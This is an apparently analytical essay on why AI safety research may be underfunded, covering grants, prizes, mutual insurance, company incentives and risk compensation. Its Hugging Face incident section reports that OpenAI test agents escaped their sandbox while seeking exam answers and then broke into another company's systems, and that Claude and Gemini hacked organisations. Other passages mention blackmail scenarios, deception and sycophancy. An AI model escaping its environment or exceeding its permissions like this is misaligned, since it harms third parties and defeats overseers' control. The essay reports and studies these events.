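Trout works for a company that insures AI systems, though the company did not fund the article. The article is mainly about whether insurers can make AI developers more careful, and the shortage of safety research is one of the market failures Trout hopes insurers could correct.

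The argument combines spillovers with fixed upfront costs. Economists consistently find more spillovers from intangible assets, such as algorithms, than from other kinds, and safety research produces mostly intangibles. A developer also has to pay for research before it knows how many customers it will have, and the cost is the same however many it gets. When more companies share a market, each has fewer sales to cover that cost. In the worked example, a single company serving the whole market would gain $80 million and fund the method, but if 20 companies split the market, none would gain enough to fund it.

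Both problems are worst for primary research, the exploratory kind that public grants usually support. Trout doubts that all AI safety research is primary. Much of it makes small improvements to established techniques, such as training models on human feedback, and companies have refined those techniques extensively. The case for outside funding therefore depends partly on the technical question of whether such refinements will be enough for much more capable systems. Many experts think developers will need fundamentally different designs, such as systems with mathematically provable safety properties. Trout thinks the right mix of refinement and exploration is unclear.

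Even so, Trout concludes that "we should strongly suspect" an undersupply of exploratory work, because the field is so young. Trout traces three of its branches to recent papers: AI control (how to use a model safely even if it is working against its operators), tests for dangerous capabilities, and the study of circuits inside neural networks. The youth of these fields suggests that much is left to discover, but it doesn't show that companies are refusing to pay for the discoveries. The authorship of the three papers is better evidence, though only anecdotal. Two came from the non-profits Redwood Research and METR, and the third came from a team at OpenAI.

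### Is AI safety a public good?

Blomquist and colleagues, a group of 16 that includes researchers at Oxford and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, apply the argument to countries as well as companies. A government that funds safety research pays for benefits that go to other countries, so they expect each government to be tempted to let others pay instead. Rivalry adds to the temptation, because a government may fear that while it funds safety research, its competitors will spend their money on military AI.

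They also distinguish public goods by how many contributors they need. A "single best-shot" good needs one success. If somebody finds a practical way to prove that an AI system will behave safely, everyone can use it, so it makes sense to concentrate money on the most promising teams. With a "weakest link" good, everyone's safety depends on whoever does worst, as when one country's careless developer releases a system that causes harm worldwide. Foundational research is mostly a best-shot problem, but adoption is closer to a weakest-link problem, because funding research does little about a developer that ignores the results.

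Published methods fit the definition of a public good much better than secret methods or models behind a paid service. Blomquist and colleagues list evaluation tools among the things that people can share widely without loss of value. This is doubtful for test questions, because developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, until high scores no longer mean much. A testing organisation may need to keep its questions secret, and could then charge for their use.

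A lower risk of global catastrophe is a public good even if it results from secret methods, since nobody can exclude others from the benefit. Whether the knowledge itself is a public good depends largely on whether somebody publishes it. A funder that wants to correct the market failure should therefore insist on publication and be wary of paying for tools that a company could profitably sell.

Blomquist and colleagues warn that if the label leads people to expect companies to give their safety research away, companies may do less of it. In the worked example, an inventor who must share the method for free can't collect the 8% that would have made it worth developing. They also worry that describing safety as a global responsibility could take pressure off the few companies and governments with the most power to improve it.

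### How the remedies change the example

The table shows what five remedies would require in the worked example, first if the method is certain to work and then if it has a one-in-four chance of working. The table leaves out harm to outsiders.

| Remedy | Certain to work | One chance in four |
|---|---|---|
| Grant to the inventor | $6 million | $9 million |
| Public institute | $10 million of public money | $10 million of public money |
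| Voluntary joint venture | $0.5 million from each of 20 members; three members are enough | $0.5 million from each of 20 members; ten members break even |
| Compulsory mutual insurance | $0.5 million from each developer, through premiums | $0.5 million from each developer, through premiums |
| Prize, paid only on success | $6 million | $36 million |

A funder has to know how much the inventor would gain to judge whether a grant that looks cheap is needed. If the inventor's true gain is $12 million, the grant pays for work that would have happened anyway, and the inventor has a strong incentive not to reveal that gain.

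A public institute avoids this bargaining and can publish everything, but it still has to decide which projects to fund and how much to spend without profits to guide it. Arrow thought the best anyone could do was to look at the returns on past research and adjust spending accordingly. He also cited the economist Charles Hitch's argument that governments tend to avoid risky research and centralise too much.

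Joint ventures have a free-rider problem. With 20 members, each pays $0.5 million and gains $4 million, but a developer that stays out gets the same benefit without paying. The venture could still survive with three members, who would each pay about $3.3 million and profit. None of them could leave without ending the project, since the remaining two would each have to pay $5 million, more than they would gain. A small group of large developers might therefore fund some methods while everyone else benefits for free. Even if the whole industry joined, the members would have no financial reason to consider harm to people outside it unless the law made them liable.

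Trout proposes a law requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If the mutual did safety research, every developer would pay for it through premiums. The mutual would also have an incentive to prevent harm to outsiders, at least where the law makes developers liable, because it would have to pay those claims.

The American nuclear industry has something similar. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators set up a mutual insurer and an organisation to inspect one another's plants. Operators must belong to the inspection organisation to buy the mutual's insurance, and inspection results affect their premiums. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes and develops safety technology. But Trout describes such cooperation between insurers as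 the exception. Nuclear operators already had liability insurance from a conventional insurer before Three Mile Island, and it did not prevent the accident.

For foundational research, the greater weakness is that insurers want to reduce claims on the products they cover. Trout accepts that they would not fund speculative new ways of building AI unrelated to those products. A mutual might pay for better tests or for agent designs like CaMeL. It would be much less likely to pay for Scientist AI, which is the kind of exploratory project where Trout's argument that markets underfund research is strongest.

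Prizes let competitors choose their own methods and cost the sponsor nothing if everyone fails. In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, Hitch describes how the US Army Air Corps once bought aircraft this way. It announced what it wanted, companies built prototypes at their own expense, and the winner received a production contract. By the time Hitch wrote, a new aircraft or missile could cost up to $2 billion to develop, more than any company could risk. The Air Force had begun to pick winners from paper designs and pay their development costs, which favoured companies that made optimistic promises. Safety prizes would likewise exclude anyone who could not afford to lose. They would also need a test that settles who has won, and nobody has a test of whether a model will deceive its users that is as convincing as a test flight is for an aircraft's performance.

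### What funders currently provide

The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which gives grants for research on making AI systems act as their developers intend. The fund had over £15 million when it launched in July 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that by February 2026 the fund had over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. The AI Security Institute also lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic organisations as backers.

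The fund is therefore partly a voluntary joint venture, in which some large developers pay for research that all developers can use. OpenAI, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, explains that outside teams can pursue ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap". This explanation resembles Nelson's account of basic research.

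Individual grants go up to £1 million, so none could fill the $6 million gap in the worked example. Grants of this size suit theory and small experiments better than training a new kind of model. Funding has also been irregular. In February 2026 the government promised a second round for that summer, but the AI Security Institute says on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. The institute does expect to offer other academic grants. LawZero's C$300 million from Canada and Germany is several times as large as the whole fund and goes to one organisation, so it is closer to the public-institute model.

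### Whether AI agents make the problem smaller

Safety research may be getting much cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that AI agents working as researchers at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

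Cheaper research can remove the need for outside money on some projects while creating it on more ambitious ones. If agents cut the cost of the method in the worked example from $10 million to $2 million, any of the 20 developers would fund it alone. The same fivefold saving would cut the cost of a $200 million method to $40 million. If that method also had $80 million of benefits, it would become worth developing, but no single developer would pay for it.

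Agents could also make copying cheaper. A rival that once needed a skilled team to reproduce a published method might give the paper to an agent instead, leaving the inventor with even less to sell. The agents at Anthropic worked on failures that researchers already knew how to measure, but exploratory research often begins without such a measure. Agents may therefore at first reduce costs least for the research that Trout thinks is in shortest supply.

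## The argument that AI companies will fund and share it themselves

In the worked example, nobody funded the $80 million method because 20 equal developers split its benefits. The real frontier is more concentrated, with a handful of companies training the models that most others build on. A large enough company would pay for the method by itself. People who expect companies to supply most foundational safety research base their argument on this point, and add that companies have commercial reasons to share what they learn.

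### What unsafe models cost their makers

Many safety failures are also product failures. A business whose agent deletes the wrong files or leaks customers' data has good reason to switch suppliers. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT so flattering that users complained, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a Sunday that the company was working on fixes, some for that day. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, accepts in *Clear-Eyed AI* that competition can make models safer in this way. OpenAI and Anthropic both had models that behaved in ways neither company wanted, and whichever fixed this first would put pressure on the other.

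Nelson thought companies with many products had the most reason to fund basic research, and for an AI company each new model is in effect another product. A company that expects to train many more models therefore has a use for foundational work, such as finding out why training on human approval produces flattery, as well as applied work, such as correcting flattery in one model.

### Why safety findings may be cheaper to share

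A company that shares a method for making models more capable helps its rivals take its customers. According to an argument from AI safety forums, sharing safety findings helps rivals less, because customers can tell that a model lacks an ability much more easily than that it is dangerous.

An AI company can lose business through a competitor's safety failure, so it can gain by helping to prevent one. If ChatGPT can't solve a client's problem, Anthropic can show that Claude solves it, and the client switches. But if ChatGPT blackmails a client, Anthropic can't easily show that Claude is any safer, because such failures are rare. The frightened client may then give up on AI altogether instead of switching to Claude.

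The statistics of rare events support the first half of this argument. By the usual standards of statistical testing, a customer would have to try about 400 tasks on each of two models to tell one that completes 60% of tasks from one that completes 50%. The customer would need about 235,000 tasks on each to tell a model that does something dangerous twice in 10,000 tasks from one that does it once.

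The claim that companies will share safety research depends on where customers go after an accident. Suppose an accident at a rival would cost a company $1 billion through lost trust in AI, and sharing a safety method would cut the chance of that accident from 10% to 5%. Sharing would then be worth $50 million to the company on average. But if the accident would also bring it $1.5 billion of the rival's business, the company would gain $500 million overall, and sharing the method would cost it $25 million on average.

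Even if the argument is right, companies would share generously and still invest too little, since much of the benefit of each company's work would go to its rivals. Another objection is that companies have a commercial reason not to share everyday safety work, much of which concerns when a model should refuse a request. Customers can see at once when one model refuses a harmless request that another fulfils, so a company whose model judges this better has an advantage over its rivals and a reason to keep its methods secret. This objection is weaker for research on deception or loss of control.

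Companies have built some channels for sharing. Anthropic is a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and standards. In 2026 the Forum announced plans to share information with a broader range of organisations outside its membership. Information that circulates only among members is closer to a club good than a public good, so downstream developers have a stake in how widely the Forum shares it.

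### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders hoped to influence rivals by example as well as by publishing, an approach they call a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives the aim as "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes several ways this could work. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and responsible practices attract talented staff, which pushes competitors to adopt similar practices.

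Amodei's main example is recruitment. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that after a few such messages, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but points out that applicants may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of how much the practice matters.

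The best-documented test of this argument is the spread of safety frameworks, in which developers describe how they will test for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic's. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, found that the number of companies with a safety framework more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12.

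Governments, as well as competition, put pressure on the companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind published its framework only days before the Seoul summit, and Meta published its own in February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic. OpenAI's quick response is therefore the clearest sign of competition, and the later growth was at least partly due to governments.

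Frameworks are also policies, so their spread is weak evidence of whether research spreads. Anthropic (2026) gave an example closer to research in a February 2026 review of its policy. To meet its own rules, it had developed more accurate classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous content such as help with biological weapons, and some other companies then built similar ones. In this case a commitment produced technical work that rivals took up, but the work was on filters rather than a safer architecture.

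Companies often loosen their frameworks after publishing them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts of their revisions failed to identify 64% of material changes under a strict standard and 30% under a lenient one, and were more likely to omit a weakening than a strengthening. The figures are uncertain because language models did much of the classifying and Zhu counted any change that cut both ways as a weakening. They are still hard to reconcile with the idea that companies compete to steadily strengthen their commitments.

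Anthropic loosened its own policy in February 2026. It had previously implied that it would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptably low. It dropped this in version 3.0, arguing that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful ones. Williams and Freund note that the company kept its existing safeguards and also promised to try to match any rival's more effective ones, if it can do so at similar cost. Such a promise helps the best practice spread, but if every company promised only to match the others, none would have to improve.

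### Adler's reply

In April 2025 Adler argued that a race to the top can make some companies safer without making every company safe enough. Adler's examples included Meta's 17-month delay. If 11 developers adopt a precaution and a twelfth does not, the public is still at risk of an accident at the twelfth. Adler therefore wants minimum requirements for every developer, to "lift up the floor", and credits Anthropic for never claiming that the race would be enough.

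Amodei now says much the same. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he argues in the November essay that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. The political scientist David Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be aligned, and that nobody should rely on the industry to restrain itself.

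Adler's reply is mainly about whether companies will adopt safety methods, and it leaves open whether they will invent enough of them. But a company that has to meet a safety standard will pay for research into cheaper ways of meeting it, so minimum requirements could increase private research as well as spread its results.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI companies gained a much stronger reason to spend money on safety. Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but did not know whose models were behind it. On July 21, OpenAI said the models were its own.

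OpenAI had been testing several of its models on a cybersecurity exam, with their safeguards deliberately reduced. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* reports that the agents used a previously unknown bug to escape the testing environment while trying to get the answers, and then got into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they got in through a malicious dataset, gained wider permissions and moved through Hugging Face's internal infrastructure. The agents took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

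OpenAI increased its safety efforts afterwards. By August 18 it had paused some training, tightened the isolation of its test environments and expanded its monitoring of models doing risky tasks. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that the company was devoting more computing power to understanding how its systems reason and act, and that it said the changes were only partly a response to the breach.

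OpenAI gave no total for its safety spending, so the size of the increase is unknown. Most of the measures it announced were for security and monitoring, which protect the company that pays for them. The extra work on how models reason is closer to foundational research. Commercial pressure after a visible failure seems to produce safety spending quickly but direct most of it at preventing the same failure.

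The incident is mixed evidence on whether AI companies will share their safety findings. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26 alongside *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and METR published its own investigation. After OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google's Gemini had hacked into three companies in May, and that Google did not disclose this until September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

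Investors do not seem to have turned against the whole industry. Anthropic went public on November 19, less than four months after disclosing its own hacks, and raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. This is some evidence against the claim that one company's failure damages all of them, although investors looking at long-run profits may forgive failures that would worry a hospital or a bank.

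### When outside money replaces company money

A second argument, published on AI safety forums in September 2026, uses the incident to explain how companies decide how much to spend on safety. A company keeps paying for safety work until more of it would no longer benefit the company commercially. If an outside funder pays for the same kind of work, the company can spend less and end up equally safe.

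Suppose a company wants $100 million worth of safety work each year. If a charity pays for $20 million of work that the company can use, the company cuts its own spending to $80 million. If the charity's work were only half as useful to the company, it would cut only $10 million. In both cases the company is as safe as before, and the charity has saved it money. To make the company safer, the charity would have to supply more than $100 million worth of useful work a year, because the company can't cut its spending below zero.

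On this view, the Hugging Face incident made companies want to buy more safety. A charity that now funds better monitoring of AI agents may be paying for something OpenAI would have built within months. But companies are unlikely to cut their own safety budgets because someone else is studying how to verify an AI treaty, or pursuing an ambitious new approach to alignment with no commercial return for years. The argument is therefore a case for funding roughly the same exploratory research that Trout thinks markets undersupply.

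The argument is a useful warning to funders, but the calculation above probably exaggerates the displacement. It assumes that outside research replaces company research, but a new finding can also make further company research more worthwhile. It also covers only companies that already pay for safety research. Most downstream developers pay for none, so they have no spending to cut. If a charity funds a safer default in free software, an app maker that would never have studied the problem gets the full benefit. People who care about preventing catastrophes may also do the work differently from people whose job is to improve a safety score, and the argument includes this difference as a reason for the former to work inside AI companies.

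### What companies publish

Published research offers a rough guide to what companies would fund anyway. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. With the help of a language model, the researchers classified 1,178 of these papers as work on safety and reliability. They divided credit for joint papers among the institutions involved.

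Across all generative AI research, companies published fewer papers than universities but received more citations. The companies had about 1,527 papers with 119,845 citations, and the universities had 3,578 papers with 78,858 citations. On safety and reliability alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. Safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities' papers.

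Strauss and colleagues criticize companies for concentrating their research on aligning and testing models before release, and doing much less on what happens once people use them. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight risky areas of use. The figures below are adjusted for shared authorship.

| Area | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
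| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| Influence on users, such as flattery and persuasion | 6 | 16 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 |

The row on accuracy fits the commercial argument well. Companies wrote less than half as many papers as universities overall, but nearly as many on accuracy, which customers notice. They wrote far fewer on misinformation, which often harms people who aren't customers. No paper from either group covered addiction to AI systems or relationships with them.

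The survey also complicates the case for outside funding. Its main criticism is that companies neglect problems that arise downstream, in hospitals or banks, but they publish most on alignment and testing, which are closer to foundational research. However, the categories are broad. Alignment includes both small improvements to training on human feedback and new theories, so the numbers can't show whether companies fund the exploratory work that advocates think is missing. Citations measure influence, not originality, and Strauss and colleagues note that universities often establish the concepts that companies later refine.

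Companies may also be publishing less. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence of a general decline in public AI research between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind may be holding papers back for competitive reasons, and that its shift from pure research to building the Gemini models probably contributed. The decline covers all kinds of AI research, so it does not show that companies are hiding safety findings. Unpublished research can make a company's own models safer, and customers who use those models will get some of the benefit, but rivals cannot build on it.

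### Anthropic's training delay

Spending on safety is stronger evidence of a company's priorities when the company gives up something it badly wants. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

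Six weeks is a long delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Moving senior people away from building more capable models is also a sacrifice, and some of those people may produce alignment methods that others can use. The delay is therefore evidence against the cynical view that companies pay for safety only after an embarrassing failure, although the summer's hacks, including Claude's, had put every developer under pressure.

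Some of the work also has obvious commercial value. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and built restricted computing clusters that make its models and technical secrets harder to steal. A company would want this protection even if it didn't care about outsiders. This secrecy may be necessary, but it doesn't help spread safety research and could discourage publication.

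The training delay invites some scepticism because it became public 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut. In September, Karpf had pointed out that Amodei's worries about AI were not strong enough to delay that debut. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) calls the announcement a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably international coordination, because the American lead over China is far shorter than that.

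Anthropic has also not committed to doing this again. Diario TI reports that Amodei presented the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. After earlier slowdowns that summer, Adler told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". A five-year research programme needs similar predictability, which it lacks if a company can reassign 100 people to safety in November and move them to other work in the spring.

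## The argument that safety research speeds up AI or invites more risk

Some people who worry about AI doubt that more safety research would be good, though advocates of public funding and of private funding both assume it would be. If a researcher found a way to make AI agents follow instructions much more reliably, the agents would be more useful, so the work might attract money to AI and speed up its development. Companies might also give more reliable agents riskier jobs. And if agents stopped causing embarrassing accidents, lawmakers might lose interest in regulating them. Evidence for one of these three claims does little to support the others.

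### From human feedback to ChatGPT

The best-known capability spillover began as safety research. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Many goals are hard to write as a formula but easy to recognise, so the researchers had people watch pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and pick the better one. They trained a separate neural network to predict those choices, and trained the robot to earn high scores from that network. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

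Christiano wanted a basic method that researchers could later extend to tasks too hard for people to judge without help. He had considered using simulated feedback, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. OpenAI then spent several years applying the method to language models.

The commercial value of training on human feedback became clear in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained this way. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest model, the feedback training used less than 2% as much computing as GPT-3's original training. The training also made the models safer in some ways. For example,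 they invented facts about half as often when they were supposed to rely on a text supplied by the user. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chat assistant made by applying much the same training to a newer model.

Christiano defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in a January 2023 forum post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. His main critic in the comments was Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated the effect at roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI.

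Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people had not noticed how good language models already were. He thought OpenAI could probably have achieved a similar effect by training the model to imitate examples of good conversations. He argued that someone else would eventually have developed training on human feedback, and that safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. He also thought that holding back useful methods would delay progress and make it more abrupt when it came.

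Habryka and Christiano were closer than they first appeared. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that this was possible, and guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, very advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed eight to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the extra money would go disproportionately to the most advanced systems.

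Estimates of how much ChatGPT's release sped up AI are guesses, and the research on human feedback is responsible for only part of the effect. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to human feedback. If the release brought advanced AI forward by eight weeks, half of that would be four weeks. If there was also a 75% chance that someone else would have developed the method in time, the research's expected contribution falls to one week. Habryka would dispute the 75%. He pointed out that the only other company with its own human-feedback system was Anthropic, which was largely made up of former OpenAI staff, so its system was weak evidence that outsiders would have developed the method independently.

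A month later, Habryka found some support in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened its users. He suspected, as an outsider, that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations without human feedback. From that guess, he concluded that the alternative Christiano had in mind did not produce a product anyone could sell.

I find the critics persuasive that human feedback helped to commercialise AI, but even Habryka's estimate is a matter of months.

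Everyone who built on the improved models also benefited from the gain in safety, so the episode doesn't show that the research did more harm than good.

### Which safety scores rise with capability

If safety work often improves capabilities, funders need a way to distinguish safety progress from capability gains. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general ability. The title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress.

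The researchers first combined the results of 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model. This score captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking, on a scale where 100% is a perfect match and 0% means no relationship.

MT-Bench, which developers used to measure how well a model's answers match human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between two anonymous models, had a 62.1% correlation. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A company could therefore raise its "alignment" score just by training a larger model. Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study tracked capability closely, and Ren and colleagues found it hard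 to predict which would.

Those models are now old, and later studies of AI agents have found more mixed results. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models choose dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability (1 would be a perfect match). Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Overall scores on this task had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a general knowledge test, but the correlation was only 0.16 for the part of the task that involved recognising harmless records. In fictional scenarios that gave models a chance to blackmail someone or leak information, the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse.

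Small samples can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 for recognising harmless records when they had tested only nine models, but it fell to 0.16 when they had tested 20.

These studies show which scores tend to rise as models improve for any reason, but they don't measure whether safety research makes models more capable. They are still useful to funders, because companies would probably pay anyway for work that aims to raise a score like MT-Bench's. Research on safety properties that don't improve with capability has less commercial value, so it is less likely to speed up AI and more likely to need outside money.

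### Whether safer systems lead companies to take more risk

In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which cancelled out the benefit. This effect is called risk compensation, and later research has often found it to be much smaller. Cohen and Einav (2003), for example, found that seat belt laws saved lives, and found no significant evidence that drivers became more reckless.

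There seem to be no comparable measurements for AI companies, but a hypothetical case shows how the effect could arise. Suppose a company will release an agent only if its chance of causing a disaster is below 1%, so it holds back an agent with a 2% chance. If a new safety method cuts the chance to 0.9%, the company releases the agent, and the public faces a risk of 0.9% instead of almost none. But if competition would have led the company to release the agent at 2% anyway, the same method cuts the public's risk by more than half.

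*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how companies might change their speed in response. In the model, three companies race through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. In the baseline scenario, the companies put 50% into capability research, the takeoff takes 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

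The danger at any moment depends on three things:

danger = (danger of having the current model + danger from the speed of improvement) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Safety knowledge builds up month by month, and a year's worth at the baseline rate cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. A slower company therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer at that level.

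Delay also hurts the company that delays, because falling behind makes it less likely to win the commercial prize. Gan adds up the danger over the whole takeoff into a total hazard, about 1.39 when the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers this total by at least 0.083. If the three companies chose one speed together, they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of just 0.0025, since none would lose ground to the others.

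Better safety research lowers the danger directly. It also means that each further month of delay removes less danger, so companies have less reason to go slowly. The table shows what happens in the model when safety research becomes more or less productive.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if companies keep 50% on capability research | Share they actually choose | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
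| 25% lower | 85.7% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Baseline | 75.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| 25% higher | 63.0% | 61.3% | 66.1% |
| 50% higher | 51.1% | 78.1% | 59.1% |
| Twice as high | 31.6% | 95.0% | 44.0% |

In this model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if companies kept the same speed, but only to 66% once they sped up in response. Across the three improvements in the table, this risk compensation cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. That is a substantial share, but better safety research still lowers the risk considerably.

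Better safety research can also make companies more cautious. In the first row, where safety research is 25% less productive than the baseline, companies race as fast as they can because waiting teaches them too little to be worthwhile. Raising productivity to the baseline makes them slow down, so the risk falls by 14 points, compared with 11 if their speed stayed the same.

These numbers all depend on assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of competition so that companies would put 50% of their computing into capability research. Gan also reports a version with a 25% chance of catastrophe, and notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. The model also holds each company's safety spending fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that companies would cut that spending in response to better public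 research.

### The White House accord

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of protection at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

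- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

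The accord sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. Its audits could still reduce risk by pushing companies to do more safety work. If every company raised the safety share of its computing from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%, even though they would also raise the capability share from 50% to 75%. If companies kept the 25% safety share and chose their speed jointly, the risk would be 4.1%.

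A voluntary promise by one company to slow down would reduce risk less than a rule for everyone. If one company slowed to the speed that all three companies would choose together, its rivals would cut their capability share only from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall to 57%, and that drop would be about 27% of the reduction from a common rule.

Gan's other way to slow the race is for every company to publish all its capability findings immediately. A discovery that reaches everyone at once gives nobody a lead, so companies would slow to the speed they would choose jointly. This complicates the usual worry about capability spillovers. But real companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

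The model does not assess how well the accord's audits would work. It also treats catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so it leaves out some of the benefits of safeguards against misuse, such as the use of AI to help develop chemical weapons.

### How a capability spillover changes the best policy

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds a case for responding to capability spillovers with more safety research rather than less. This companion paper uses the same takeoff scenario, but replaces the race with a regulator that controls how a single company divides its computing power. The regulator wants to minimise the chance of catastrophe without delaying any level of capability by more than 12 months or reducing services to customers too much.

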